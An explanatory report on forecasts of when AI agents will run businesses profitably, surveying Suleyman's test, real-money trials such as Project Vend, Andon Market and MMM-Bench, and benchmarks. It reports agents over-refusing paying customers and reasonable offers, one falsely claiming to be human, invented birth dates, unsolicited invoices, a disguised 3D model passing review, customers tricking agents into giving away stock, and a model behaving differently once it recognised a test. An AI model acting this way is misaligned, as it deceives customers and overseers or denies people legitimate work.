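# When AI agents might become reliably profitable, and how far to trust forecasts of AI timelines

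## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent with the goal of selling phone cases can look up what sells, write to a supplier, put up a web page, buy advertising, settle a customer's complaint and use the week's sales to decide what to order next. Most agents today consist of a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) and software that carries out the actions the model chooses.

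Companies pay for agents that write code or answer customers, and a few experimenters have given agents whole businesses to run. These uses encourage forecasts that AI will soon "make money", which can mean three different things: that an agent runs a business at a profit on its own, that a firm profits from using agents under human supervision, or that the company selling the agents makes a profit. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

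### Three kinds of profit

Autonomous operation means that an AI agent runs a business and no human makes the business decisions, though humans may do physical or legally required tasks. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* publicly documents a very small case. A human opened the accounts that an AI system legally cannot open, gave the agent a prepaid card with $100 on it, and left it to choose the product, the price and where to look for customers. On the second of sixty days, revenue was zero. The forecasts discussed here are about businesses of this kind, run with more money and for longer.

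Most success stories in the press are instead about companies that use agents under human supervision. One is Polsia, run by Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera. According to Digi24's *Companiile cu venituri de milioane de dolari care au un singur angajat*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, Polsia has 10,000 paying customers, possibly $10 million in revenue this year, and no employees besides Broca. AI systems write the code, find the bugs, answer the email, sign up subscribers and issue refunds. But Exame's *Unipessoas milionárias* (2026) makes clear that Broca decides what the company does. Polsia's customers are other entrepreneurs who hope its AI tools will help their businesses, so its revenue is no evidence that those businesses earn anything.

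Profit figures are scarce in this group, because founders and survey firms prefer to report revenue. Digi24 also reports that the payments company Stripe counts thousands of one-person operations on its platform with revenue above $1 million, a number that doubled between 2023 and 2025. Entrepreneur's *7 New AI Tools That Run a One-Person Business in 2026* cites a survey by Intuit, which sells accounting software, in which 43% of small and midsize American businesses credited AI with raising their revenue. Neither figure accounts for costs. The only clear profit Digi24 reports is about $3,000 a month, made by Troy Johnson, a Florida entrepreneur who used AI to program an app about credit-card benefits.

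Whether the sellers are profitable depends on the measure used. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the same six months. All three figures are correct, but they count different things. The net loss includes a $72.4 billion charge for the increased value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. The adjusted figure leaves out pay in the form of shares and some gifts to charity. In the third quarter, Anthropic lost $567 million on operations but took in more cash from them than it paid out, according to Tom’s Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres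 à la hausse* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is on track to burn $45 billion in cash over 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information.

None of this bears on whether an agent can run a shop. What an agent-run shop spends on a commercial model is a cost to the shop and revenue for a company like Anthropic, so a price cut helps the shop but hurts the seller unless sales grow enough to make up for it.

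### Profit after which costs?

Anthropic's three results for one half-year differ only in the costs that each includes, and an agent-run shop with a few thousand dollars of sales raises the same problem. Net profit here means revenue minus all costs:

net profit = revenue − (goods + advertising + wages + computing + supervision)

Wages are what the business pays people for work such as packing parcels. Computing is the bill for running the agent. Supervision is the time of anyone who watches the agent and corrects it, at what that person's time would cost to buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent runs an online shop for six months:

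| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 |
| Goods | −$11,000 |
| Advertising | −$4,000 |
| Wages | −$1,500 |
| Computing | −$2,400 |
| Supervision (one hour a week for 26 weeks, at $60) | −$1,560 |
| Net profit | −$460 |

The shop lost $460, counting the costs of computing and supervision. If the owner leaves out computing because the agent's developer pays for it, the shop made $1,940. If the owner leaves out only supervision, it made $1,100. If the owner leaves out both, he or she can report a profit of $3,500 on sales of $20,000, a higher margin than many shops earn.

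Computing can be a large expense. Broca told the Wall Street Journal that he was losing money while he used Claude to handle customers' requests, because he paid by usage. He has since switched to free, open-source Chinese models. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání* puts the bills for agents that run around the clock at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and adds that many solo founders end up paying model companies what they saved in wages. The model companies have to pay for computing too. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, or about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. This was the company's largest cost, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

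Supervision is easier to overlook because nobody bills for it. A founder who checks on an agent every evening may believe that it runs the business alone. But if the founder also sets the prices, the business is not operating autonomously, whatever its accounts show. Supervision therefore matters both as a cost and in deciding whether the case counts as autonomous.

### Why "reliably" needs a number

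"Reliably profitable" has to mean a net profit in most of a stated set of comparable attempts, because one profitable business proves little about the agent that ran it. The product may have caught on by luck, and people publicise successes more than failures. The definition needs to specify how many attempts are made and what share of them must succeed.

The result depends heavily on how many businesses the agent runs and how many must make a profit. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of making a profit with any one business, and that the businesses succeed or fail independently. If it runs ten, the chance that at least one makes a profit is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, so anyone looking for a success story will almost certainly find one. The chance that six or more make a profit is only about 5%. With three businesses, the chance that two or more make a profit is about 22%, so this agent would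 pass a "most of three" test fairly often. Ten is a rough compromise between reducing the role of luck and limiting the expense of running real businesses.

Assuming that the ten results are independent is generous, because businesses run by copies of one model may share its weaknesses. If the model habitually underprices, all ten businesses will underprice. Their results will then be similar, and will provide less information than ten attempts by different founders would. The threshold of "more than half" is also a convention. Many businesses that people start lose money in their first six months, so requiring nine in ten to be profitable would hold agents to a standard that few human founders meet.

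### Suleyman's test

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, made the best-known attempt to turn "AI makes money" into something checkable. In 2023 he proposed replacing the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in written conversation. Suleyman argued that chatbots had become so good at conversation that measuring what an AI system can do would reveal more. His "modern Turing test" gives the system $100,000 and the goal of making $1 million. In an interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he described the system researching what people want, inventing a product, negotiating with a manufacturer, having the goods shipped directly to buyers, selling them online and producing the marketing. He used dollars as a convenient unit for measuring progress,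 and making money was not necessarily the point.

Sources give different dates for when Suleyman expected a pass. In June 2023, Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* reported that he expected one within two years, so by mid-2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* also reported a two-year forecast, but for AI that creates and sells products autonomously, which is much less demanding than a tenfold gain. His book, *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, predicted a pass with a few minor human interventions within a year and a fully autonomous one probably within three to five years, according to the passage a reader copied out in *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. Counted from publication, the second window runs from September 2026 to September 2028. Suleyman has since guessed that he wrote the proposal in 2022,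 which would mean the window closes in 2027.

No report of a pass, with or without minor interventions, had turned up by early December 2026. The two-year date in Fortune and the one-year date in the book have both gone by without such a report, while the three-to-five-year forecast is still open. In December 2025, Suleyman conceded in Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript* (2025) that agents "don't really work yet" and said he expected them to become very good in the next couple of years. One of the hosts named 2027, and Suleyman moved on to another subject without confirming it, though people sometimes credit him with that forecast.

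If anyone had announced a pass, people would have argued about whether it counted, because the test's terms are ambiguous. "Make $1 million" might mean $1 million in sales, which a shop can reach at a loss by repeatedly buying and reselling stock. Fortune's version is to turn $100,000 into $1 million, a gain of $900,000. The Decoder's version requires a $1 million profit, so the system would finish with $1.1 million. The wording is "on Amazon" in the book but Amazon "or online somewhere" in the interview. "A few months" could mean three or eight. Suleyman allowed for a little human intervention where the law requires it, and the book's earlier date allows for a few minor interventions without specifying which count as minor. He did not specify whether the $100,000 has to cover computing costs.

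The most serious omission is the number of attempts allowed. When people restated the test on the podcast, they left out online retail and required only that a model turn $100,000 into $1 million. An agent could then stake the whole sum on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold payout, and it would pass one time in ten. If ten agents did this independently, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even if none of them had any business skill. Yet an agent that earned a steady 20% on its capital in every business it ran would fail the test each time, although it would be the more important invention.

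Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) turned the test into a formal question, to which users of the forecasting site attach probabilities. It replaced Amazon with "a retail web platform" and changed the deadline to the end of 2029. The headline still includes the phrase "a few months", which has to be defined in the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened.

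### The 2027 question

A question about reliable, autonomous profit has to fix the terms that Suleyman left open. The following one does most of that, and serves as the running example from here on:

> By 31 December 2027, will a published trial show that more than half of the businesses run by AI agents ended in profit? The trial must include at least ten newly founded real businesses, each run for six months by an AI agent with no human making its business decisions. Profit is measured after all costs, including computing.

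Changing any condition in the question changes the probability of a "yes", sometimes by a lot. Leaving computing out of the costs makes a "yes" more likely, as the invented shop showed. Requiring only one business in ten to be profitable makes it almost certain. Letting a human approve prices and large orders once a week would also make a "yes" more likely, but the question would then be about supervised agents. Simulated businesses would be easier to set up and cheaper to lose, and no real customer would have to pay.

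The "newly founded" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an agent starting a business has to find its first customer. Jucan (2026), in *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere*, reported that a Silicon Valley startup was offering $1 million for a business so that it could put an AI system in charge. A business bought that way already has customers, suppliers and perhaps a profit, and an agent might keep it profitable for six months merely by not disrupting it.

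Other changes would make a "yes" harder, such as requiring nine profitable businesses out of ten or setting a minimum return. As the question stands, a profit of one dollar counts. If six businesses in ten had to achieve Suleyman's tenfold gain, nearly all human founders would fail. The effect of changing the trial's length is harder to predict. A new business tends to spend first and earn later, so one month might be harder than six. Two years would give the agent time to recover its starting costs, but also more time to make a ruinous mistake.

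To be finished by 31 December 2027, a six-month trial must start by the end of June, or by the end of April if the write-up takes two months. The trial will therefore mostly test agents available in the first half of 2027, and an excellent model released that autumn would come too late. The answer can also be "no" without any agent failing, if nobody pays for ten real businesses and publishes the accounts. The probability of a "yes" is roughly the probability that someone runs and publishes a suitable trial, multiplied by the probability that the agents pass it, so someone can be optimistic about agents and still think a "yes" is unlikely.

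Some gaps remain. A laboratory testing its own model could record computing at its internal cost, when an outside customer would pay several times as much. The list price is the sensible choice because the question is whether a business could survive on these terms. Unsold stock can also change the result. If $1,000 of the goods in the invented shop were still on the shelf after six months, valuing them at cost would turn the loss of $460 into a profit of $540. Research staff count as supervision if they warn the agent about a bad supplier, but not if they only watch it to record what it does.

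The wording also lets one successful published trial settle the question, even if many others failed. The 30% agent from before has a 5% chance of passing a trial of ten businesses by luck. If five groups each ran such a trial, the chance that at least one passed would be about 21%, so a careful judge would want to see the results of all five.

### Putting a number on it

A probability forecast is a number from 0% to 100% that someone assigns to an event with a deadline and resolution criteria, such as 35% on the 2027 question. "AI will soon make money" has no deadline or resolution criteria, so no outcome could count against it.

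Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 12 of 60 earlier products reached the market by the date their makers announced, the base rate is 20%, and a forecaster might start at 20% for the next product and adjust for what is special about it. Choosing the reference class, here the 60 earlier products, is difficult, especially when the event being forecast has never happened before.

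Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 35% chance, about 35% of them happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. For example, someone who gives every event the same base rate may be right on average but of little help with any particular case.

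The Brier score measures how close a person's forecasts came to what happened. It is the average, over all their forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the 2027 question 35% scores 0.35² = 0.1225 if the answer is "no" and (1 − 0.35)² = 0.4225 if it is "yes". A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

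## Have AI agents made money on their own so far?

In published trials with real money, AI agents have run vending machines, a shop, a café, four radio stations and 23 small online businesses. Only the vending machines in Project Vend seem to have reached a steady profit, and their human operators kept rebuilding the system while it ran.

### Vending machines

Most of these trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. Its first well-known trial was Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic in the latter's San Francisco office in 2025. An agent named Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed a small vending business for the staff. Its instructions, as quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius chose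 the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to The Decoder, Andon Labs handled the physical stock.

The business lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, but thought better tools and models could fix most of the mistakes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff intervened regularly.

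For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave it software to track customers, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. The Decoder called the business profitable in *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that by June 2026 Petersson doubted that humans could do much better with the office machine.

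It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and working methods changed too. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* attributes much of it to procedures. Claudius now had to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, so its prices went up and its promises became more realistic. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

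Customers could still ruin the business by tricking the agent. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running their own vending machine to give away its entire stock. The machine went bankrupt, losing hundreds of dollars, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The profit in Project Vend is evidence of progress, but it doesn't help much in answering the 2027 question. Claudius's original customers worked in the building and could message it whenever they wanted a snack, so it did not have to find them. The machines were also branches of one business, so they count as a single attempt.

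### A shop and a café

In a much more expensive test in April 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders cared more about learning what Luna could handle than about retail margins. Luna picked the stock, hired staff after interviews over Google Meet, and ran the accounts, prices and work schedule. About two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop did not make a profit in that time.

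The shop's balance had most likely fallen from $100,000 by about $38,000 after four months and $40,000 after five, though published figures disagree. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on the New York Times, described the shop as "down $62,000" after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 was left after five months, and an SFGate reporter who visited the shop gave the same balance. For both accounts to be true, the shop would have had to gain about $22,000 in one month, more than its revenue for all five. The $62,000 was therefore most likely the money remaining, not the loss.

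The net loss was probably more than $40,000. Five months' rent was $37,500, and computing cost about $20,000, according to etailment. If all of the roughly $20,000 in revenue went back into the account, Luna spent about $60,000. After rent and computing, that would leave about $2,500 for stock, decorating and the wages of two or three employees in San Francisco, so Andon Labs almost certainly paid some of these costs with other money.

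Revenue of about $4,000 a month would not have covered the rent under any manager. Luna made many mistakes, but nobody ran a similar shop with a human in charge, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from those mistakes and how much from the difficulty of selling books and candles at that rent.

Luna was not fully autonomous either. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when it breaks a rule, so that staff can step in. Staff prompted Luna to consider an employee's case, then reviewed and carried out the dismissal it recommended. They also intervened several times when Luna overlooked employment law. Some of this is the legally required work that the 2027 question allows, but prompting an agent to reconsider an employee looks like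 a business decision.

The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a little over $21,000. An agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, managed it, and human baristas made the coffee. About a month later, it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, with much of the money spent on one-time setup costs, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Andon Labs, puts the loss under Gemini at about $6,000 over several months. The balance had already fallen by about $16,000 in May, so the $6,000 figure probably excludes the setup costs. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with a GPT model from OpenAI, but warned against comparing the two because Gemini benefited from the opening publicity.

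### Online businesses with a few hundred dollars

Online businesses need no lease, and trials of them can be small enough to repeat. Andon Labs gave each of four AI models a radio station and $20. All four spent the money, and only Gemini got a sponsorship, worth $45, according to Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*.

Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents, gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350, a computer and the instruction to grow the business. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports no new revenue and five new users. The agent spent $99.50 on a service that supplies people to test apps, and set up the campaign so that the testers would be paid to buy the product. That left $250.50 in cash. The title gives a loss of $447. The rest of that loss, about $350, is presumably the cost of computing.

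Its next trial gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing from customers and together spent about $360 in cash and $2,800 on computing. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. The researchers stopped the run and voided the invoices. If a few recipients had paid, the agent could have reported a profit, so a trial has to specify which sales count as well as which costs.

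### Make Me a Million-Bench

The largest and most recent of these trials is Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench. It ran on Pion, a platform where people can hand a business to agents that have email, a phone, banking and a browser. Andon Labs released a preview of Pion in September 2026 and published the MMM-Bench results on 5 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

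Every business had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website, and the agents could start other agents to help them. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, which was the method Bottleneck Labs' agents had relied on. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell only things that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that the models passed some tasks to a human. Astra alone made 21 such requests.

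All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each loss, from $18 at Exhibit Volume to $503 at Same Day Funeral Programs. The table adds up the losses by model. Its spending figures are each model's loss plus the revenue that Faisal reports.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
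| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything because the ranking was by average profit and Astra spent the least. All three models lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten them. Andon Labs attributed Astra's win to "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." The same approach would fail the 2027 question, since a business without sales can't end six months in profit.

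Fable's results are more interesting for a forecast. It took in 41 cents for each dollar it spent, compared with 9 cents for Neon. Its best product was a report that builders need to show that a design meets energy rules. The business selling it, Rescheck Desk, took in $316 from four sales in a little over three days. That covered about 70% of its spending, leaving a loss of $134.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. With the same clicks and the same average sale, a 4% rate would have raised Fable's revenue from $698 to about $1,640. That would still have been about $70 less than it spent, even if the extra orders cost nothing to fill. But most of Fable's loss seems to have come from visitors who left the site without buying.

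These results exclude the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish. In two of the other trials, computing cost roughly $4,000 a month per agent. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents each used about $400 worth in three days, and Luna's bill was $20,000 over five months. If the MMM-Bench agents used computing at that rate, each business cost about $430 to run for 77 hours, more than twice its average loss of $183. The actual cost may have been higher or lower. Still, a small online business is hard to make profitable if it has to earn $4,000 a month just to cover its computing.

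Seventy-seven hours is enough to test whether an agent can start a business. Fable's agents put up websites, bought advertising, took payments from strangers and delivered what they had sold. No agent in Bottleneck Labs' trials got that far. The trial also allows a fair comparison of the three models, since they had the same tools, rules and dates.

The experiment can't show whether any of these businesses would have become profitable, because it lasted only 77 hours, less than 2% of six months. New businesses pay for a name, a website and their first advertisements before they have reviews, returning customers or any idea of which advertisements work. If Rescheck Desk's $134 went mostly on setup, it might have been in profit by January. If it kept losing money at that rate, its $1,000 would have lasted about 24 days. Several of the businesses also sold Christmas products, for which demand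 would soon have vanished, so their prospects are even harder to judge. Human founders would probably have done badly over the same three days too, but the experiment didn't include any for comparison.

A short trial also hides some weaknesses, so a longer one would not necessarily make the agents look better. Luna's worst memory lapses took weeks or months to appear, and an agent that runs for three days has little to remember.

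MMM-Bench already meets several conditions of the 2027 question, with more than ten newly founded businesses, real customers and published results. A version that ran for six months, counted computing costs and kept humans out of the business decisions would qualify. At $1,000 per business, the starting capital would be the smallest expense.

### Profits on prediction markets

The largest reported gains come from trading. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, often $1, if a stated event happens. A $1 contract priced at 35 cents implies a probability of about 35%. An AI system that estimates probabilities better than the market can profit by buying underpriced contracts and selling overpriced ones. One account that traded on AI forecasts reportedly grew from $35 to $1.94 million, and one fund reportedly gained 6%.

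People do a large part of the work in such systems. Someone typically writes the trading software, picks the markets, limits how much the system can stake, and watches for errors. They may also change the strategy when it stops working. Readers can't tell from an account's balance how many of these decisions a human made, or how much the computing and the human's time cost.

People have heard of this account because it grew so much, multiplying its money about 55,000 times. If every bet is fair, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that, whatever the order and size of the bets. Among a million traders who all gambled for such a gain, luck alone could produce about 18 winners. Few people gamble that hard, so the account may well have had a real advantage. But accounts that started with $35 and lost it don't make the news, and without knowing how many there were,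 nobody can work out how often this strategy succeeds. A 6% gain is easier to believe from an ordinary method, but a few good months could also explain it.

Even a real advantage in trading would not show that an agent can run a firm. A market already has buyers and sellers, a listed price and written rules for settling every contract, and the agent doesn't have to manage suppliers, deliver goods or handle refunds. In MMM-Bench, by contrast, each agent had to invent something worth buying and then find someone who wanted it. Trading profits are also hard to expand, because they come from other traders' losses and shrink as more systems exploit the same errors.

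The 2027 question does not explicitly exclude trading. If someone founded ten companies that only traded on prediction markets, a judge would have to decide whether they were "real businesses". Their results would also be far from independent.

### Why the businesses failed

Finding customers was the most common problem. Bottleneck Labs' first agent could not post on Reddit because its browser tools were inadequate, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements. Bottleneck Labs' later agents together got only 76 views of paid advertisements. Andon Market had a good location but was empty when SFGate's reporter arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. The 12 sales in MMM-Bench are an improvement, though working access to Google's advertising explains part of it. The choice of model also mattered, since Fable made 11 of those sales with the same tools as the other two models.

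Agents set prices both too low and too high. Claudius sold below cost, while Luna asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. GPT 5.6 Sol changed the price of its app six times in twelve hours before making it free. Claudius's pricing improved when it had to look up costs first, which any developer can require of an agent. Knowing what customers on a particular street will pay is harder than looking up costs, and Luna's book pricing suggests that newer models don't get this right automatically.

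Memory has improved least. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months has to write notes and find them later. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. By the time it recommended dismissal, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Earlier, Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). It also muddled the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. Similar lapses continued with a newer model. In July, running on Claude Fable 5, Luna recorded "no issue" after an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. The volume of work also matters. When about 25 journalists at Fortune sent requests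 to another Andon Labs agent at once, it recorded some items as bought when they had not been.

Some of the mistakes at the café look more like a lack of common sense. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

Newer models have improved most clearly at refusing customers' unreasonable requests. Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one, and Gemini at the café often agreed to unreasonable requests, such as 99% off. The GPT model that replaced Gemini was much harder to persuade. The agent that the Fortune journalists tested also rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as official. Luna, however, stayed extremely lenient with employees. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the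 shop with no staff, and gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. Petersson welcomes its kindness to staff, but etailment reports that he also points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

Legal identity is also an obstacle, and making a model more capable doesn't remove it, because the model is still not a person. Websites ask for a date of birth or for someone to accept their terms. In MMM-Bench, Neon twice made up a birth date, Fable refused to enter a false one, and Astra would not accept terms on a business's behalf. Pion removes part of this obstacle by providing the bank account and the card. The 2027 question removes more of it by letting a human do whatever the law requires a human to do.

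Agents' excessive caution seems to have worsened. At the café, the GPT model turned down an influencer with 17,000 followers who offered publicity in exchange for free food and drink. In MMM-Bench, Astra read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it refused paying customers whose orders it could have filled in time. According to ZenML's account of Andon Labs' talk, one possible explanation is that developers train models hard to resist people who try to trick them, and the models then also refuse reasonable offers. If so, the training that stopped agents from giving away stock has also lost them sales.

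## How fast are agents improving at work that earns money?

The real-money trials are too few and too different from one another to show a trend. Benchmarks are better for this because researchers give roughly the same standard test to one model after another. In about a year, the best score tripled on a simulated vending business and rose about sixteenfold on real freelance projects. It is harder to tell how close that brings agents to a profit.

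### A simulated year of vending

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the spot. If it misses that fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent that loses track of its own decisions does badly.

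| Date | Best model | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The newest figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best agent therefore ends the year with about a quarter of that.

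When agents will close that gap depends on how the record score grows. Andon Labs' straight-line fit to the record scores rises by $822 a month, which would bring the best agent to $63,000 in the summer of 2031. If the record instead keeps tripling every year, the best agent would get there in early 2028. Both curves fit the past year's records reasonably well.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, although it leads on freelance work and made 11 of the 12 sales in Andon Labs' latest real-money trial. 新智元 reports that Fable recognised the benchmark from the paper describing it and treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, when an agent recognises a simulation, its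 score may reflect how it behaves in a test, which could be better or worse than how it would run a real shop.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients once paid for, instead of a simulation. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

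When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) launched the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, then 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months after the launch. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%.

Some of this rise came from the test setup rather than better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave agents a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until the first one fixed it. The gain is real because an agent's owner could use the same setup, but adding the same critic again can't be expected to produce a similar gain.

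The evaluators have to be human, which makes the index slow and expensive to run. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where its average was about right. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%. One reason is the difficulty of opening the files in the right program and inspecting them. GPT-5.5 had disguised a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge would catch this only by looking at the model itself. An agent running a business alone has the same difficulty whenever it checks its own product before shipping.

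### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR times people on a large set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026) stresses that the hours are those of human work. A model may need far less time or far more.

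In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025.

The faster rate has held up. If the horizon doubles every 135 days from GPT-5's level, it reaches 16 hours in late August 2026; at 210 days, it would take until March 2027. In September 2026, Ballerano reported that METR's tests no longer gave reliable figures above 16 hours because the best models completed nearly all the long tasks. METR responded in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities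 relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

Many of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. The new set also includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Choosing what a shop should sell seems more like designing those tests than like fixing a program. Profit is easy to measure eventually, but this takes months, and profit depends on much besides the choice of products.

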